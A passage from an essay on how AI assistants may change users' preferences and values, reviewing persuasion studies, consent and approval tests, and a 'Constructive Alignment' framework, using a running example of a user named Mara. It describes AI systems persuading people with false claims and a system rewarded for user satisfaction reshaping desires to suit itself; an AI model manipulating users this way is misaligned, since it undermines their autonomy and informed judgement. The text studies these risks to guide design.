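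These were opinions about policy after a short chat, not considered judgements about how to live. But the AI changed them by supplying information, which considered judgements are supposed to rest on, so this is still a problem for the judgement account. The total number of claims the AI made predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. So Mara's sense that she has looked into something carefully may be poor evidence that she has.

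In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but an assistant that talks to Mara every day can repeat itself many times, which the experiments didn't test.

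Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a shift that did last, at least for two weeks, in a much smaller study. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and 47 returned for the follow-up. A chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when the chatbot urged leniency, and was 6.81 two weeks later. It rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot urged strictness, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversations.

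However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The average in the neutral condition started near the midpoint, so it might not show this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a study that chose the direction of the chatbot's push at random would be more convincing.

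### Consent in advance

One proposal is that a system should change people's desires only in ways they already want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests judging a recommender system by what people want their future preferences to be. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. On this view, it is bad for a system to change her preferences against such a wish or to keep her from a change she wants. The system can't simply remove every desire that conflicts with her ideals, because people are often happy to keep a guilty pleasure.

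*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that ideal conditions, such as full information and enough time to think, already express preferences about what one's preferences should be like. If so, engineers who appeal to ideal conditions instead of asking people are still relying on what people want to want.

Consent works best when a person has some idea of what she is agreeing to. Mara can agree to try a rehearsal, knowing that she may come to want another, much as people take up running hoping to enjoy it. But she can't consent to a change she has never thought of, and the assistant may persuade her just by describing it.

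It is also unclear how long consent should last. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She gave the first instruction for this kind of moment, but she may also have changed her mind for good reasons. Or a system rewarded for her future satisfaction might have changed her mind by soothing her worries about her health.

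### Approval before and after

A stricter test would require approval from both the earlier and the later standpoint. Mara's three-day plan fails it, since the change scores 2 by her original desires and being left alone scores 15. But suppose she already loves music and company, so her original desires give each day in the choir 8. The plan then scores 16 by those desires, which beats the 15 for being left alone. If her new desires would give her old routine 1 a day, the change scores 20 by them and the old routine 3, so the plan passes.

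Carroll and colleagues propose a stronger version, which requires a plan to do at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of desires the person could come to have. This protects Mara from changes that only her altered self would welcome. However, it can also rule out a plan because of desires she would have only if someone manipulated her. For Bob and Diana, the only plan that passes is inaction.

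Asking only the earlier and later selves is less restrictive, but both can be wrong. Bob's conversion caused his later approval. And Huck Finn would probably reject his sympathy for Jim from both standpoints, since he thought it was wrong to help a slave escape before and after he helped Jim.

### How the change came about

Other rules depend on what caused a change instead of who approves of it. For example, under the instructions that Sharma and colleagues wrote for grading conversations with Claude, a user's values haven't been distorted if she has thought about the chatbot's view, made it part of her own outlook and feels that the result represents her, even if she has changed her position. The same is true if the chatbot helped her put into words something she already valued, or corrected a factual mistake and her values changed as a result.

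Rules like these might distinguish Bob from Diana, if false claims converted Bob and nobody misled Diana. They are harder to apply when they depend on whether a person feels her new view is her own, because a skilled persuader, like Carlsmith's brainwasher, could produce that feeling. Engineers could more easily check whether the system's claims were true, whether it left out opposing evidence, and whether the user knew what it was trying to do.

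Even complete honesty wouldn't settle every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate changes that come from learning or reasoning from those that come from drift, a person's own decision, or a transformation in her life. Changes of the second kind don't leave her better informed. A man who loses interest in sailing after his daughter is born hasn't necessarily discovered that sailing was overrated. An assistant could follow rules about accurate information and still not know whether to remind him about the boat.

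### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Kanwal and Tran think alignment should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, not just satisfy the preferences people have. In their model, each person has several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values. The model tracks beliefs separately, and it distinguishes what the algorithm does from how its designers have arranged the interaction, such as the way an app presents options.

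The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | What it asks of Mara's assistant |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit the conflict between her passing wants and her deeper commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her, at the end of the period, without strong reason to wish things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences within a set distance of how they would have developed under some baseline |
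| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing the factual errors behind her preferences |
| Empowerment | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants |

Some of these constraints would permit the change in the three-day example. Reflective endorsement depends on how Mara feels at the end, and by then she is content with her new pursuit. An assistant could also make her more coherent by talking her out of her belief that sleep matters. Preventing such changes therefore depends largely on bounded influence.

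Kanwal and Tran say they want to limit both how much a person changes and how fast. But in their formulas, both limits apply to the gap between her preferences and the baseline. Suppose Mara's liking for the new pursuit is 9 points above the baseline from the second day onwards. The gap uses up 18 points of the total allowance by the end of day three and 261 by the end of a 30-day month. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would exhaust a fixed allowance, whether the new pursuit was puzzles or choral singing.

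The choice of baseline can make a difference. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure the layers of preference and how large the limits should be, so the framework needs further work before engineers could install it on Mara's phone. They suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. This is sensible because a parking app has far fewer chances to change Mara than a daily companion does.

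### Education and new experience

Forbidding systems to influence people's desires at all would rule out much of what people want from educational and therapeutic systems. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone whenever her desires develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. Telling Mara about an open rehearsal would count if it led her to want to sing. So would teaching a boy enough algebra that he started to enjoy it. If the ban also covered friends, teachers and books, people's values would hardly develop at all.

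Doing nothing isn't always possible, either, because any feed has to show something. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 people that changed the emotions users expressed by altering what appeared in their feeds. They also point out that people accept a good deal of deliberate influence. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit, and health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* therefore holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

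This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't entitle a system to do whatever a teacher may do. It would be bad teaching to get pupils to love whichever homework was quickest to mark, and a system scored on satisfying its users has a similar incentive to make them want whatever is easiest to provide. Pupils also hear from parents, friends and other teachers, who may disagree with their teacher. If Mara relies on one assistant to get her news, plan her evenings and talk over her problems, there may be much less to counter its influence.

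The assistant could still tell her when the next open rehearsal is and mention that people who go sometimes want to go back. Its engineers could score it without counting whether she joins. She might come to want something new, but the system would not score higher for changing what she wants.
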